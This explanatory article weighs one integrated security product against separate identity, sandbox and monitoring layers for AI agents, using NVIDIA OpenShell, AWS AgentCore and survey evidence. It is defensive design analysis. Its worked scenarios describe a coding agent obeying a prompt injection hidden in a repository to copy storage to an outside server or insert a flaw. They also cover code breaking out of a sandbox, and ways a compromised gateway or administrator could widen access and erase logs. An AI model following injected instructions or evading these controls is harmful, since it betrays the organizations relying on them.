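# One integrated security product or separate layers: identity, sandboxing and monitoring, and the single point of compromise

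## What identity, sandboxing and monitoring tools do, and what it means to combine them

An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions through tools, such as running code or changing files. Organizations that run agents control them with three kinds of security software. An identity tool issues, checks and revokes the credentials (keys, passwords, short-lived tokens) that a person, program or agent acts under. A sandbox is an environment that limits which files, networks and system functions a program can reach. A monitoring tool records what a system does and raises an alarm or stops the activity when the record looks wrong.

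According to the head of the security startup JetStream, interviewed in *The 10 Hottest AI Security Tools Of 2026* (Alspach, 2026), many businesses have tried to assemble these controls themselves from various tools and open-source components. JetStream and a number of much larger suppliers now offer the combination as one product. Separately built tools must pass credentials, data or decisions to each other, and a single product has fewer of these handoffs that can go wrong. But one flaw in the product, or one break-in at its supplier, may defeat every protection at once. Whether a single product lowers risk depends on what exactly it combines.

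### One action through three controls

Suppose a software company's coding agent can read the company's code repository, run code and use the company's cloud account. A developer asks it to repair a failing test. The test needs a sample file from cloud storage, so the agent writes and runs a short script to download it.

The storage service refuses anonymous requests, so the script needs a credential. In a well-run setup, the agent has an identity separate from the developer's, and the identity tool gives it a token that permits reading from one storage folder and expires within the hour. The storage service checks that the token is genuine, is still valid and permits the requested operation. A request to delete the folder would fail this check.

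The script runs in a sandbox. It can open the repository's folder but not the developer's home directory, which may contain other keys, and it can connect only to addresses on a list. The storage service is on the list, so the sandbox lets the request through. Monitoring logs the time, the agent's identity, the program that opened the connection, the destination and the outcome. Ten thousand downloads in a minute would set off an alarm, but a single file looks like ordinary work.

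Suppose an attacker hides an instruction in the repository for any agent that reads it to copy the whole storage folder to an outside server. Security researchers call this prompt injection. If the agent complies, the credential check passes, because the token permits reading. The sandbox then blocks the upload, unless its list of permitted addresses is broad enough to include that server. In that case the only protection left is the log, which helps only if someone acts on it in time. Engineers call this arrangement defense in depth, the use of several protections so that one can fail without the whole system failing.

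The controls also depend on each other. An alarm does little good unless it causes the identity tool to revoke the token and the sandbox to halt the script. This requires the agent's name in the log to match its name in the identity tool's directory. If the company bought the three tools from three suppliers, each of these steps requires different suppliers' products to work together.

### Two platforms that combine them

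NVIDIA announced OpenShell, an open-source runtime (the software layer in which agents execute), in March 2026. Its central design decision is to enforce policy outside the agent's process. Coding agents such as Claude Code have their own guardrails, but those run inside the agent, and NVIDIA worries that a compromised agent could override them.

In an October account of the design, NVIDIA (2026) lists four components. The gateway is the control plane, where administrators manage a product's settings, permissions and updates. The supervisor checks outbound requests against policy and controls access to credentials. The sandbox isolates the agent and restricts its access to files and processes. The policy prover uses formal logic to check whether a policy's permissions stay within the limit set by the organization. Instead of the supervisor and the prover, earlier documentation listed a policy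 engine and a privacy router, which decides whether a request goes to a local or an outside AI model. The current version still runs a policy engine and a router for model traffic within each sandbox.

The earlier edition of NVIDIA's *How OpenShell Works* traces a request step by step. Applied to the coding agent's download, the path looks like this:

1. The script opens a connection to the storage service. A proxy inside the sandbox intercepts it and identifies the program that opened it.
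2. The proxy passes the destination, the port and the program's identity to the policy engine, which compares them with the written policy.
3. If nothing in the policy matches, the proxy blocks the connection and logs the refusal. If something matches, the traffic goes on to the storage service.
4. Where the operator has turned on decryption, the proxy also checks the method and path of each web request.

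The last step lets the agent read a file while blocking it from writing through the same interface. The proxy also intercepts traffic to AI models, but handles it before the policy engine is involved. The agent never holds real credentials. According to NVIDIA's current product page, the supervisor keeps them outside the agent's workload and substitutes them only after the network and authorization checks have passed.

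In NVIDIA's OpenShell, a single component, the supervisor, handles identity, sandboxing and monitoring. According to the current edition of *How OpenShell Works*, it is responsible for process limits, file access, network traffic, credentials, model traffic and security logs. Policy updates, credentials and logs all travel over the same authenticated connection between the supervisor and the gateway.

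NVIDIA's October article places the supervisor completely outside the sandbox, but its documentation places it inside every sandbox, where it starts the agent as a restricted child process. The difference matters because, if the documentation is right, an agent that breaks out of its restricted process would be in the same sandbox as the supervisor, which handles the real credentials.

Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, sells Bedrock AgentCore as a set of hosted services. AWS's *Overview* lists thirteen of them, which customers can use together or independently. On AgentCore, the coding agent would run in a session that the runtime service isolates from other sessions. To fetch its file, it would call a storage tool the company has registered with the gateway service. Policy, which is attached to that gateway, checks each tool call before it runs against rules about which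 tools the agent may use, for what actions and under what conditions. Identity supplies the credential from a token vault, which AWS says releases a credential only to the combination of agent and user that first obtained it. Observability records each step for later inspection.

Policy works at the gateway, so it covers only what passes through there. A script that opened its own network connection from inside the session would presumably need some other control. OpenShell's proxy intercepts every outbound connection. The two products therefore check actions at different points, though both makers can fairly say theirs checks every action of the kind it handles.

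### How far the market has consolidated

The Agent Security Index, a directory of agent security products, listed 102 tools on November 20, 2026. Of these, 42 were open source and 28 had been acquired or belonged to a parent company. Buyers who want separate layers can still find them, since the directory has separate categories for identity and authorization (16 tools), audit and observability (13), and platforms that watch and control agents as they run (23).

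The figure of 28 probably understates large companies' share of the field. The directory's "acquired or parent-owned" label doesn't cover the guardrail services that Amazon, Microsoft and Google run in their own clouds, or Meta's open-source tools. The directory also gives every listing equal weight, so Vigil, an open-source scanner whose code last changed in January 2024, counts as much as a large security company's main platform. Market shares would be a better measure, but the directory doesn't include them.

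Companies that make these tools are still being acquired. Agent Security Index's *AI agent runtime security platforms in 2026* (2026) records Google's purchase of the cloud security company Wiz in March 2026, lists Protect AI as part of Palo Alto Networks, and notes a deal between the compliance company Vanta and Pillar Security that had been signed but not closed in November. It names six products as single suites, including Cisco AI Defense and Palo Alto's Prisma AIRS. These suites combine finding agents, attacking them in tests and watching them at work, which is a different set of functions from identity, sandboxing and monitoring. Buyers should therefore check which functions a "unified" product covers.

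Suppliers are moving toward the combined product from different starting points. According to Alspach's survey, the password manager 1Password has extended its access platform from people to machines and agents, and has added discovery of agent activity. CrowdStrike, which began by monitoring computers, added a switch in November to halt agents. Cloud providers are doing the same. Kelly's *Trust and security top of mind* (2026) reported on December 1 that governance, observability and security were a key focus of AWS's new agent strategy. KBY Technologies' *AWS IAM for Agents, Bedrock Gateway and Greenlight* (2026) covers the accompanying preview of identities for individual agents.

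### Four meanings of "consolidated"

A company that says it has consolidated its security tools may mean any of four things:

- One supplier: the same company sells and supports all the tools.
- One codebase: the tools run the same software, and therefore share its flaws.
- One control plane: administrators manage all the tools from the same place.
- One trust root: all the tools accept the same key, account or supplier without further check.

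The number of suppliers a firm has can differ from the number of codebases it runs. When one company acquires another, they become one supplier on the day the deal closes, but their code stays separate until engineers merge it, which may take years or never happen. A firm can also have two suppliers and mostly one codebase, as it would if it ran OpenShell through Red Hat in one division and directly from NVIDIA in another. Red Hat, the enterprise software company, is a key contributor to OpenShell and is working with NVIDIA to integrate it into Red Hat's platform.

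A shared codebase does not imply a shared control plane. OpenShell's gateway, policy engine and sandboxes can all run on the customer's own servers, and NVIDIA's *Which AI agent sandbox runs fully on-premise with auditable policy-as-code* says that no component contacts NVIDIA. On that description, a flaw in the code would affect every customer, but an attacker who broke into NVIDIA's network would not control anyone's gateway, though a poisoned update would be another way in. AgentCore allows several suppliers under one control plane. The security company Check Point made its checks generally available inside AgentCore Policy around December 1, according to EconoTimes' *Check Point Integrates AI Security Checks With Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Policy*. The checks screen traffic at AWS's gateway for prompt attacks and leaks of personal data, among other things.

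The trust root is the easiest of the four to overlook, because it does not appear on an invoice. AWS promotes AgentCore's identity directory as the "single source of truth" for all of an organization's agent identities, which is also a fair description of a trust root. A company can have a single trust root without buying an integrated product. Suppose the coding agent's owner buys its sandbox, monitoring and cloud account from three companies, and lets administrators log in to all three through the same identity provider. The owner then has three suppliers, three codebases and three control planes, but whoever takes over the identity provider can log in to all three products.

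### Failure and compromise

A single point of failure is a component whose breakdown stops the whole system. Critics of integration often use the term to also cover a single point of compromise, a component whose takeover gives an attacker control over several protections at once.

According to NVIDIA's documentation, if OpenShell's gateway goes down, the supervisors in running sandboxes keep the last configuration that worked, and the limits on files and processes stay in place. Nobody can start a new sandbox or change a policy until the gateway returns, but the outage is hardly a breach, because the coding agent remains confined.

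A takeover is much worse, because the gateway delivers network policy and credentials to running sandboxes and collects their logs. Whoever controlled it could open the coding agent's path to an outside server, give the agent a stronger credential and alter the central record afterwards. The file and process limits would hold for a while, because changing them requires recreating the sandbox, but the gateway can do that too. Gateways could start without configured authentication until version 0.1.6, released on October 27, 2026, according to Agent Security Index's *NVIDIA OpenShell*.

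Breakdowns and compromises need different remedies. A second copy of the gateway protects against a breakdown, but not against a stolen administrator's key, and it gives an attacker another machine to target.

### Design principles from the 1970s

Engineers were weighing shared mechanisms against separate ones long before agents existed. In 1975, Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder proposed eight principles for designing protection into computer systems. *A Contemporary Look at Saltzer and Schroeder’s 1975 Design Principles* revisits them, and four are relevant to integration.

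Economy of mechanism means keeping the design as small and simple as possible. Flaws that allow unintended access don't show up in normal use, so people have to find them by inspection, and they can inspect only a limited amount. Complete mediation means checking every access to every object for authority, and updating any saved result when that authority changes. Separation of privilege means requiring two keys held by different people, so that one theft or one dishonest administrator is not enough to gain access. Least common mechanism means minimizing the mechanisms that several users share and all depend on.

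Economy of mechanism and complete mediation tend to favor integration. One checkpoint is easier to inspect than three checkpoints and the connections between them, and when the company revokes the coding agent's token, no separate tool continues to rely on an outdated authorization decision. Separation of privilege and least common mechanism tend to favor separate layers, because under these principles a shared component is itself a danger.

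These principles apply only loosely here, however. Saltzer and Schroeder wrote about common mechanisms with the users of a shared computer in mind, and applying the idea to protections that share a component stretches it somewhat. Economy of mechanism can also count against integration, since a platform of thirteen services is not small. They offered their principles as warnings of likely trouble, not as absolute rules, and that seems the right way to use them here.

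The reference monitor is an older concept that defines more precisely what a good checkpoint needs. It is a component that checks every attempt by a person or program to reach a file, a device or any other resource. It must be impossible to bypass or tamper with, and small enough for people to examine thoroughly. The primary source is Anderson (1972), *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, a report for the US Air Force. The reference monitor is part of the trusted computing base, which is all the hardware and software that has to work correctly for the security policy to hold. A flaw anywhere in it can break the policy. The term "trusted computing base" became standard through the US Defense Department's evaluation criteria, the "Orange Book", which first had its orange cover in August 1983 (Schafer, *If A1 is the Answer What was the Question*).

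OpenShell's supervisor is recognizably a reference monitor for the coding agent. It starts before the agent does, and ordinary network traffic cannot leave without passing through its proxy. But it is larger than a reference monitor should be, because it also sets file permissions, injects credentials, forwards model traffic and sends logs, and all of that code is part of the trusted computing base. Three separate tools would probably contain more code in total, but a bug in the logging tool would not be in the same component as the cloud account's real key.

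## The case for one integrated product

Supporters of integration worry more about seams, the places where tools connect, than about bugs inside the tools. They argue that attackers look for seams, so a company with fewer of them is safer. According to Microsoft's *Foundry study highlights the benefits of a unified security platform*, attackers who have obtained someone's credentials often study the company's systems and then target "the seams between security solutions". In the foreword to IBM Institute for Business Value's *Capturing the cybersecurity dividend*, executives of IBM and the security company Palo Alto Networks write that "every integration is a potential point of entry for bad actors."

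The number of possible seams grows faster than the number of tools. A set of n tools has n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so three tools can have three seams and ten tools can have 45. Most pairs never exchange anything, and a company can route everything through a central hub, which needs only one connection per tool. Even then, somebody has to build, secure and maintain a connection for each new tool.

The security writer Bruce Schneier made an older version of this argument in 1999, when he called complexity the worst enemy of security. *Complexity Is the Worst Enemy of Security* (2025), an essay on his principle, explains his reasoning that complex systems are easier to attack and harder to secure. Economy of mechanism and complete mediation, two design principles from 1975, also support the argument.

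The argument depends on what the parts of the integrated product share. ITWeb's *Countering cyber tool sprawl with security platforms* (2026) reports that the research firm Forrester defines a security platform as several controls from one supplier, with one interface and one underlying data model. The data model matters most, because two tools behind a shared interface can still produce conflicting results. The IBM Institute for Business Value concedes that suppliers "all too often" build a single interface over products that run independently.

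### How seams fail

If the owner of the coding agent buys its identity tool, sandbox and monitoring from three suppliers, the tools may identify the agent differently. The identity tool might use the name "test-repair", the sandbox its container number, and the cloud logs the role it uses to read storage. An analyst who sees that role download ten thousand files then has to work out which sandbox to stop, and she may stop the wrong one if five agents share the role.

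Logs can fail to match even when the names agree. One tool's clock may run two minutes fast, or one tool may record each web request while another records only the connection that carried it. To find out whether the agent copied the storage folder to an outside server, the analyst has to link a download in one log to an upload in another, and she can only guess at that link unless both logs record the same request number.

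Some actions take a path that no tool checks. The agent could write stolen data into a file in the repository, and a build server outside the sandbox could then publish it. The identity tool allows the agent to read the data and the sandbox allows it to write the file, so each supplier can correctly report that its product worked. A single product would catch this only if it also covered the build server. AgentCore's policy service has a similar limit, even though it belongs to one supplier's range, because it checks only what passes through its gateway.

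Connecting two tools also requires a credential. To stop a suspicious script, the monitoring tool needs one account that can revoke tokens in the identity tool and another that can halt sandboxes. Both accounts are more powerful than any the coding agent holds. An attacker who steals them could lock out the defenders or shut down their sandboxes. This is probably the best way to read the claim that integrations are points of entry.

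Separate layers also need someone to maintain the connections between them. Different teams may run the identity, sandboxing and monitoring tools, and the engineer responsible for the script that connects them may have left. *Consolidate & Conquer*, a Microsoft blog post (Schwaab, Saad and Kidman, 2025), gives the example of an integration that breaks and stops forwarding alerts. Staff watching for those alerts would see the same thing as on a day with no incidents.

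The remaining failure is delayed revocation. After the company revokes a credential in one tool, another tool can still accept it by relying on a decision it saved earlier.

### A credential revoked at noon

The numbers in this example are invented. The identity tool issues tokens that last an hour. The storage service accepts any token that is genuine and unexpired, without checking with the identity tool again. The sandbox refreshes its permissions every 15 minutes, and log entries reach the monitoring tool five minutes late. At noon an administrator learns that the coding agent is following an attacker's instructions and revokes its credential.

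The identity tool stops issuing tokens immediately. But if the sandbox refreshed its permissions just before noon, it lets the agent connect to storage until 12:15. If the agent received its current token just before noon, the storage service accepts that token until 1:00. An agent inside the sandbox needs both the connection and the token, so it loses access by 12:15. If the attacker has copied the token to another machine, the sandbox can't block its use, and the attacker can have access until 1:00.

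Those are worst cases. If the revocation happens at a random point in both cycles, the average exposure is about 7 minutes from inside the sandbox and 30 minutes with a copied token.

Now suppose one product handles all three functions from a single record, and every request to storage has to pass through it. The revocation changes the record at noon, so the next request fails.

| Event | Three separate tools, at the latest | One shared record |
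|---|---|---|
| The agent loses access from inside the sandbox | 12:15 | 12:00 |
| A copied token stops working | 1:00 | 12:00 |
| The logs can confirm that access from the sandbox has ended | 12:20 | 12:00 |
| The logs can confirm that use of the copied token has ended | 1:05 | 12:00 |

The late logs also caused a delay before noon. If a log entry alerted the administrator, the misuse had begun by 11:55 at the latest.

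This comparison overstates the integrated product's advantage. The storage service belongs to the cloud provider and will accept a token for an hour, and a shared record inside the security product does not shorten that time. The exposure falls to zero only if every request goes through the product or the agent never holds the real token. NVIDIA's OpenShell takes the second approach. A company could build the same arrangement with a separate proxy.

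Large products also keep copies of their records on many machines, and the copies take time to update. In OpenShell, for example, a revocation made while the gateway was down would presumably not reach running sandboxes until the gateway returned.

The owner of three separate tools can narrow the gap too. Five-minute tokens cut one worst case from 60 minutes to 5, and a refresh every minute cuts the other from 15 minutes to 1. However, the shorter tokens require twelve times as many token requests, and agents lose access within five minutes if the identity tool goes down. Open standards for passing revocations between suppliers can narrow the gap further. The owner still has to choose these settings and keep them consistent across three products, which supporters of integration would say nobody does in practice.

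### What the surveys found

Many buyers already accept the case. In a 2026 survey by the consulting firm BCG, most security chiefs had consolidated their suppliers in 18 of the 24 product categories it tracks. The evidence that consolidation makes companies safer comes mainly from surveys, and security suppliers paid for most of them.

The best-known figures come from *Capturing the cybersecurity dividend*, which IBM and Palo Alto Networks published in January 2025. According to IBM (2025), its researchers and Oxford Economics surveyed 1,000 executives in 21 industries and 18 countries between July and September 2024. The average organization had 83 security products from 29 suppliers. Organizations that had moved further toward a single platform reported detecting security incidents 72 days sooner and containing them 84 days sooner.

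If detection and containment follow one another, the two gaps add up to 156 days. *IBM 2026 Cost of a Data Breach Report* (Underhill, 2026) gives an average of 247 days to identify and contain a breach, and a saving of 65 days for organizations that use AI and automation extensively in their security work. The surveys cover different organizations and years, so the comparison is rough, but it would be surprising if consolidation alone saved more than twice as much time as extensive automation.

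The way the study measured consolidation may explain part of the gap. Executives rated their own organizations on four questions, and the IBM Institute for Business Value averaged the answers into an index. Three questions concern consolidation and the use of platforms. The fourth asks how well and how regularly the organization identifies and removes outdated security products. A well-run department would do this however many suppliers it had, so the index partly measures good management.

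Some of the other answers also look too good. Among organizations that had adopted platforms, 80% said they had full visibility into potential vulnerabilities and threats, compared with 28% of the others. Few security engineers would claim full visibility. Adopters were also far more likely to call security a source of value (96% compared with 8%). Gaps this wide suggest that executives who were pleased with their security programs gave favorable answers to every question.

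Cisco, which also sells an integrated range of products, took more care over bias. For *The 2021 Security Outcomes Study*, it hired the polling company YouGov to survey more than 4,800 security and technology professionals in 25 countries in mid-2020, without telling them who sponsored it. The Cyentia Institute, an outside research firm, then looked for links between 25 security practices and 11 outcomes, using a statistical model that considered all the practices together. Having well-integrated technology raised the estimated chance of reporting a successful program by about 10.5 percentage points. Only regularly replacing older technology with the best available raised it more, by 12.7 points. That result complicates the case for a single supplier, because the best available tool in each category often comes from a different company.

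A second survey in mid-2021, Cisco's *Security Outcomes Study, Volume 2*, covered 5,123 people in 27 countries and included data about how organizations achieved integration. About 69% of organizations that bought from a preferred supplier reported strong integration, compared with 49% of those that bought products with ready-made connections and 49% of those that built their own. Buying from one supplier seems to help, but many organizations that connected separate products themselves also thought they had succeeded.

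Microsoft's evidence is weaker. It commissioned the research company Foundry to survey 156 senior technology decision-makers in June 2024, all at organizations with at least 500 employees. Those with more security tools reported an average of 15.3 incidents, and those with fewer reported 10.5. Microsoft calls this an increase of more than 31%, but it is an increase of 46%; a drop from 15.3 to 10.5 would be 31%. The larger problem is that the extra tools may not have caused the extra incidents. Companies under frequent attack have good reason to buy more tools, and large companies tend to have more tools and more incidents.

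### Does consolidation cause the better results?

Hiding the sponsor, as Cisco did, stops respondents from flattering it, but they can still overrate themselves. Cisco's second survey shows how much this can matter. Of the organizations that outsourced detection and response, 89% rated their capabilities as strong, compared with 75% of those with internal teams. Yet the organizations that outsourced reported taking about 13 days to respond to an incident, while those with internal teams reported about 6. Cisco offers several possible explanations, including overconfidence, and advises readers to use the finding to start discussions rather than make decisions.

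Good management could also explain the whole correlation. A well-run security department is more likely both to clear out old products and to detect intruders quickly, even if clearing out old products does nothing to speed detection. Woods and Seymour (2024), in *Evidence-based cybersecurity policy?*, reviewed 18 studies of security measures, including Cisco's, and found a clear example. Organizations that required a second proof of identity at login paid the ransom in 69% of ransomware cases, compared with 81% for organizations that did not. A login check has no obvious effect on whether a company can restore its files, so it is more likely that organizations with such checks are better prepared in general.

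Little research has been done without a supplier's sponsorship, and none of it directly compares one integrated product with separate layers. Tanriverdi, Kwon and Im (2020), in *Data Breaches in Multihospital Systems*, studied 446 American hospital groups from 2009 to 2017 and found support for the idea that groups can reduce breaches by standardizing their data security products across member hospitals. This is encouraging for supporters of integration, but a group that used the same three suppliers at every hospital would also count as standardized.

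Chu and Cavusoglu (2025), in *The Role of Enterprise Systems Sourcing on Cybersecurity Breaches*, used recorded breaches instead of self-reports. They followed 1,783 US public companies from 2007 to 2017 and measured how many suppliers each used for four kinds of business software, such as accounting and human resources. They conclude that companies with fewer suppliers had fewer breaches, but their ordinary regression shows a significant link only for breaches that began inside the company, not for total breaches.

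The link with total breaches appears after a correction for hidden differences between companies. The correction relies on how concentrated suppliers are among other firms in the same industry, which should influence a company's own choice of suppliers without directly affecting its breaches. But that influence is weak. Its F-statistic, a measure of strength, is 6.22, and economists commonly want at least 10. The corrected estimate is also too large to be plausible for a change of accounting software. Taken literally, it implies that a company one standard deviation above the average in standardization would suffer about 99% fewer breaches than an average one.

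The newest large dataset supports both sides. According to Underhill, IBM's 2026 breach-cost report lists both security complexity and supplier compromises among the biggest contributors to the cost of a breach. SecureWorld's *2026 Cost of a Data Breach Report* (2026) gives the sample as 602 organizations in 16 countries. All of them had been breached, so the data cannot show whether complexity makes a breach more likely.

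Supporters can reasonably reply that demanding randomized evidence would rule out nearly every security recommendation, since nobody is going to assign companies at random to one supplier or ten. Woods and Seymour argue that correlations backed by technical understanding are a reliable way forward, and the technical explanation here is good. An agent with a revoked token can keep reading files for an hour, and a shared record can prevent this. Several surveys with different sponsors and methods also support the case for integration.

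The reply supports integration better than it supports consolidation. The technical explanation is about tools that share names, permissions and logs, while many of the survey figures are about how many products or suppliers a company has. Deloitte's *How CFOs can turn cybersecurity spend into measurable risk reduction* treats fewer suppliers, integrated capabilities and better security as separate results, and warns that none automatically produces the next. If a company replaces three suppliers with one but receives three acquired products behind a common login page, its products are still not integrated. On present evidence, it seems fair to believe that real integration shortens some exposures, but to put little weight on any particular number of days saved.

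### One product for a small team

A team of three cannot know ten security products well, because each has its own settings, alerts, updates and quirks. This argument holds even if the survey figures are wrong. Schwaab and colleagues note that separate products require expertise in each, and often programming skill to connect them. Updates alone are a burden. Chu and Cavusoglu point out that, in business software, SAP publishes security fixes every month and Oracle every quarter. A customer of both has to plan around two schedules. Large organizations have the same problem. IBM Institute for Business Value's *Capturing the cybersecurity dividend* (2025) quotes a security director at a US national laboratory who would rather not have "29 panes of glass" to look at.

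Woods and Seymour's review weakens the survey case but supports this one. They found that how an organization runs a security measure seems to matter more than whether it has the measure. Two of the best predictors of fewer incidents were closing off unnecessary ways into the network and installing updates promptly. If careful operation matters that much, a small team may be safer with one decent product that it keeps up to date than with ten excellent ones that it doesn't.

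The direct evidence is modest but supports the same conclusion. In Cisco's second survey, the advantage of a preferred supplier was somewhat greater for small and midsize firms than for large ones. Of the organizations with strong integration, 28.5% had automated monitoring, analysis and response, compared with 4.1% of those with weak integration. Automation was associated with the largest gains where staff were weakest. Among organizations without strong security staff, 36% reported good detection and response if they had automated none of the three processes, and 79% if they had automated all of them. These results are again self-reported, and a weak team is not necessarily small.

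One product can also be too much for a small team, since learning to configure AgentCore's many services may take as long as learning a few simple tools. A small team will also find it hard to tell whether a product's parts share one record or only a login page. The security chief of Quorum Cyber, a Microsoft partner, calls a merely shared login page "integration theatre" in Computer Weekly's *Platformisation or platform theatre?*, and suggests asking suppliers whether a compromised identity gets the affected device quarantined in under a minute. A team of three can run a similar test during a product trial by revoking a test agent's credential and timing how long its requests keep succeeding.

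## The case for separate layers

Supporters of separate layers assume that every security product will eventually fail, so a team that relies on just one will be exposed when it does, even if the team maintains it well. *Defense in Depth*, an undated paper from the US National Security Agency, states that all security products have flaws and that attackers will eventually find one they can exploit. It recommends putting several mechanisms between the adversary and the target.

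### From trenches to computer networks

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Defense in Depth*, by its historian Thomas Wellock, traces the term to the French and German armies of the First World War, which dug deep systems of connected trenches so that breaking the front line would not let an enemy through. The people responsible for the safety of the first plutonium reactors, at Hanford in Washington state, borrowed the military language. Their "lines of defense" included trained operators, sealed fuel rods, shielding walls, backup cooling and a "last ditch" device that would destroy the reactor to save the operators' lives. The phrase "defense in depth" seems to have entered nuclear safety in 1958, also at Hanford.

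Nuclear engineers came to use "defense in depth" for both extra copies of a protection and protections of different kinds. *Historical Review and Observations of Defense-in-Depth* (Drouin, Wagner and colleagues, 2016) illustrates both with a ship. Four reasonably reliable engines are less likely to all fail than one excellent engine is to fail, and a mix of nuclear steam and diesel engines is safer still.

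The US military applied the idea to computer networks around 2000. A Joint Staff brochure from February 2000 compares a network to a medieval castle and warns that using the same method on successive barriers may not work against a variety of attacks. The NSA paper likewise says each mechanism should present "unique obstacles". Yet its example of layering is a firewall at the outer boundary of a network and another at an inner boundary. The inner firewall can apply finer rules, but the two are still nearly the same obstacle.

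*Human error* (Reason, 2000) compares each layer of defense in a hospital or power plant to a slice of Swiss cheese whose holes keep opening, closing and moving. Harm usually happens only when the holes in many slices briefly line up.

Perneger (2005), in *The Swiss cheese model of safety incidents*, notes that the model emphasizes randomness rather than deliberate action. That is a serious limitation in security, because an attacker can look for the holes and keep trying. If a set of layers lets through one in a thousand independent attempts, someone who tries a thousand times has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. This is a good reason for the NSA paper's advice that each layer should detect attacks as well as block them, because the attacker then risks discovery with every failed attempt and may be stopped before making a thousand.

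### Multiplying the miss rates

Call the probability that a layer fails to stop an attack its miss rate. If n layers fail independently, with miss rates p₁ to pₙ, an attack gets past all of them with probability

p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

*AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) uses this rule to explain why AI developers combine several safety techniques. A single technique that fails 1% of the time leaves a 1% chance of disaster. Ten techniques that each fail 10% of the time are individually less reliable, but the chance that all ten fail is 0.1¹⁰, or one in ten billion.

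That figure holds only if the ten techniques fail independently. If they always fail together, as Dung and Mai point out, the chance of disaster is 10%, ten times the chance with the single better technique. Real layers are presumably somewhere between failing independently and always failing together.

The rule also requires that every layer whose miss rate is multiplied be able to stop the attack in question, a condition people usually leave out. A layer that can't stop the attack has a miss rate of 1, so including it doesn't lower the combined miss rate.

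*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D, 2026) works through an example with an insurance company's AI assistant. The miss rates are illustrative, so only the pattern matters. When a user types a malicious instruction, the model misses 40% of attempts, an input filter misses 30% and an output filter misses 50%, so 6% get through all three. When the instruction is hidden in a retrieved document, 42% get through, largely because the input filter never examines retrieved documents. When a user tries to retrieve a file they have no right to see, the three layers let every attempt through. Only an access check on each document reduces that share, to 2%.

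*A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Kexin Chu, 2026) states as a theorem that a control at one layer of an agent system has no power to detect an attack localized at another. The theorem doesn't cover attacks that pass through several layers, which several controls may have a chance to stop.

### Three attacks on the coding agent

The software company's coding agent shows how much the condition matters. Suppose its identity tool, sandbox and monitoring each independently miss 10% of the attacks they can stop. Multiplying the three rates gives a success rate of one attack in a thousand, which is correct for only one of the attacks below.

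| Attack | Identity tool | Sandbox | Monitoring | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An outsider steals the agent's token and reads files that the token permits | 1 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Code breaks out of the sandbox and tries to delete the storage folder | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.001 |
| The agent obeys a hidden instruction and adds a flaw to code it may edit | 1 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

If an outsider steals a genuine token and makes requests within its permissions, those requests pass the identity check. The sandbox doesn't restrict them because the outsider is working from another machine. Monitoring might detect an unfamiliar address.

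The code that breaks out has to get past all three controls. After leaving the sandbox, it still needs a credential that permits deletion, because the agent's own token permits only reading, and it has to avoid setting off an alarm early enough for someone to intervene. But if the code finds a suitable key in the developer's home directory, the identity check no longer stops it and the chance of success rises to 0.01.

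The flawed edit is the hardest to stop. The agent has permission to change the file and does so inside the sandbox, so monitoring has to detect that an ordinary-looking edit is harmful. The miss rate is probably higher than 0.1. Kexin Chu warns that agents can also cause harm through a combination of authorized actions, none of which is harmful alone.

If the three attacks were equally common, the average chance of success would be about 0.067, or 67 times the advertised figure. But attackers choose their methods, and one who understood this setup would avoid the sandbox. The company should therefore base its plans on a 0.1 chance of success.

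The table also shows where another layer would help. A second sandbox would cut the breakout figure to 0.0001 and leave the others at 0.1. Assuming the same miss rate, tokens that work only on the agent's own machine would cut the theft figure to 0.01, and an independent review of every edit before release would do the same for the flawed code figure.

These numbers don't depend on how many suppliers the company uses, since one product with the same three functions would produce the same table. The multiplication rule favors separate suppliers only if their products' misses are more independent than those of a single product's functions. Supporters of separate layers have a more direct argument, based on who controls the protections.

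### Dividing trust

Suppose an administrator wants to steal the contents of the storage folder, or an attacker has taken over her account. Either could give an agent access to every file, add an outside server to the sandbox's list of permitted addresses, and delete the log entries afterwards. If one account can make all three changes, the miss rates are irrelevant, because whoever holds the account can switch off the controls instead of evading them.

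Reason gives the example of the Chernobyl nuclear plant, where operators violated procedures and switched off successive safety systems, which created the immediate trigger for the explosion. The plant had several protections, but the same people could disable them one after another.

Divided trust means that no single account, administrator or supplier can grant access, lift sandbox restrictions and also erase the logs. It applies separation of privilege, the two-key principle from 1975, to the whole set of controls. A dishonest administrator who holds only one of these powers needs an accomplice or another stolen account to use the others.

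Control over the log is probably the most important power to separate, since a log is weak evidence about anyone who can edit it. Suppose one administrator in a hundred misuses their access in a given year, misuse leaves a trace in the log nine times out of ten, and honest administrators always leave clean logs. If administrators can't edit the log, a clean log lowers the probability of misuse from 1% to about 0.1%. If they can edit it and always remove traces of misuse, every log looks clean, so the probability stays at 1%.

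Accountants have long dealt with the same problem by separating duties, so that no one person approves payments, handles the money and keeps the books. A clerk with all three jobs could pay a fictitious supplier, pocket the money and record an ordinary purchase. If a colleague keeps the books and checks them against the bank statement, the clerk has to persuade her to join in or hope she is careless. Similarly, the identity tool approves access, the sandbox controls what the agent can reach, and the monitoring tool records what the agent does.

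The same argument applies to suppliers. If one company can push updates to all three tools, a dishonest employee there or an intruder in its network may be able to do what the administrator did. Buying from three companies removes that danger, but it does not help much if the products still share a trust root, such as the identity provider that administrators log in through. The NSA paper calls the systems that manage keys "lucrative" targets for this sort of reason, and says they should be highly resistant to attack.

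Determined criminals can defeat divided trust. Bunn and Sagan, in *A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats*, describe the 2004 robbery of Northern Ireland's Northern Bank, whose vault opened only if two managers worked together. The thieves kidnapped both managers' families, forced the managers to help and took £26 million. Still, they had to coerce two people instead of one. In one database that Bunn and Sagan cite, conspiracies of several insiders made up about 10% of the crimes. That suggests most insiders act alone, though a database of crimes can't show how many people gave up because they needed a partner.

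Divided trust could also slow the response to an attack, and fast response was a large part of the case for integration. If two people have to agree before anyone can halt a compromised agent, the delay helps the attacker. The company can avoid this by letting any one authorized person or tool revoke a token or stop a sandbox, while requiring two to issue a stronger token or loosen the sandbox.

This also partly addresses the complaint about seams. If the monitoring tool's accounts in the other tools can only revoke access and halt agents, someone who steals those accounts can shut down the company's agents but can't give them more access.

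### When an extra layer makes things worse

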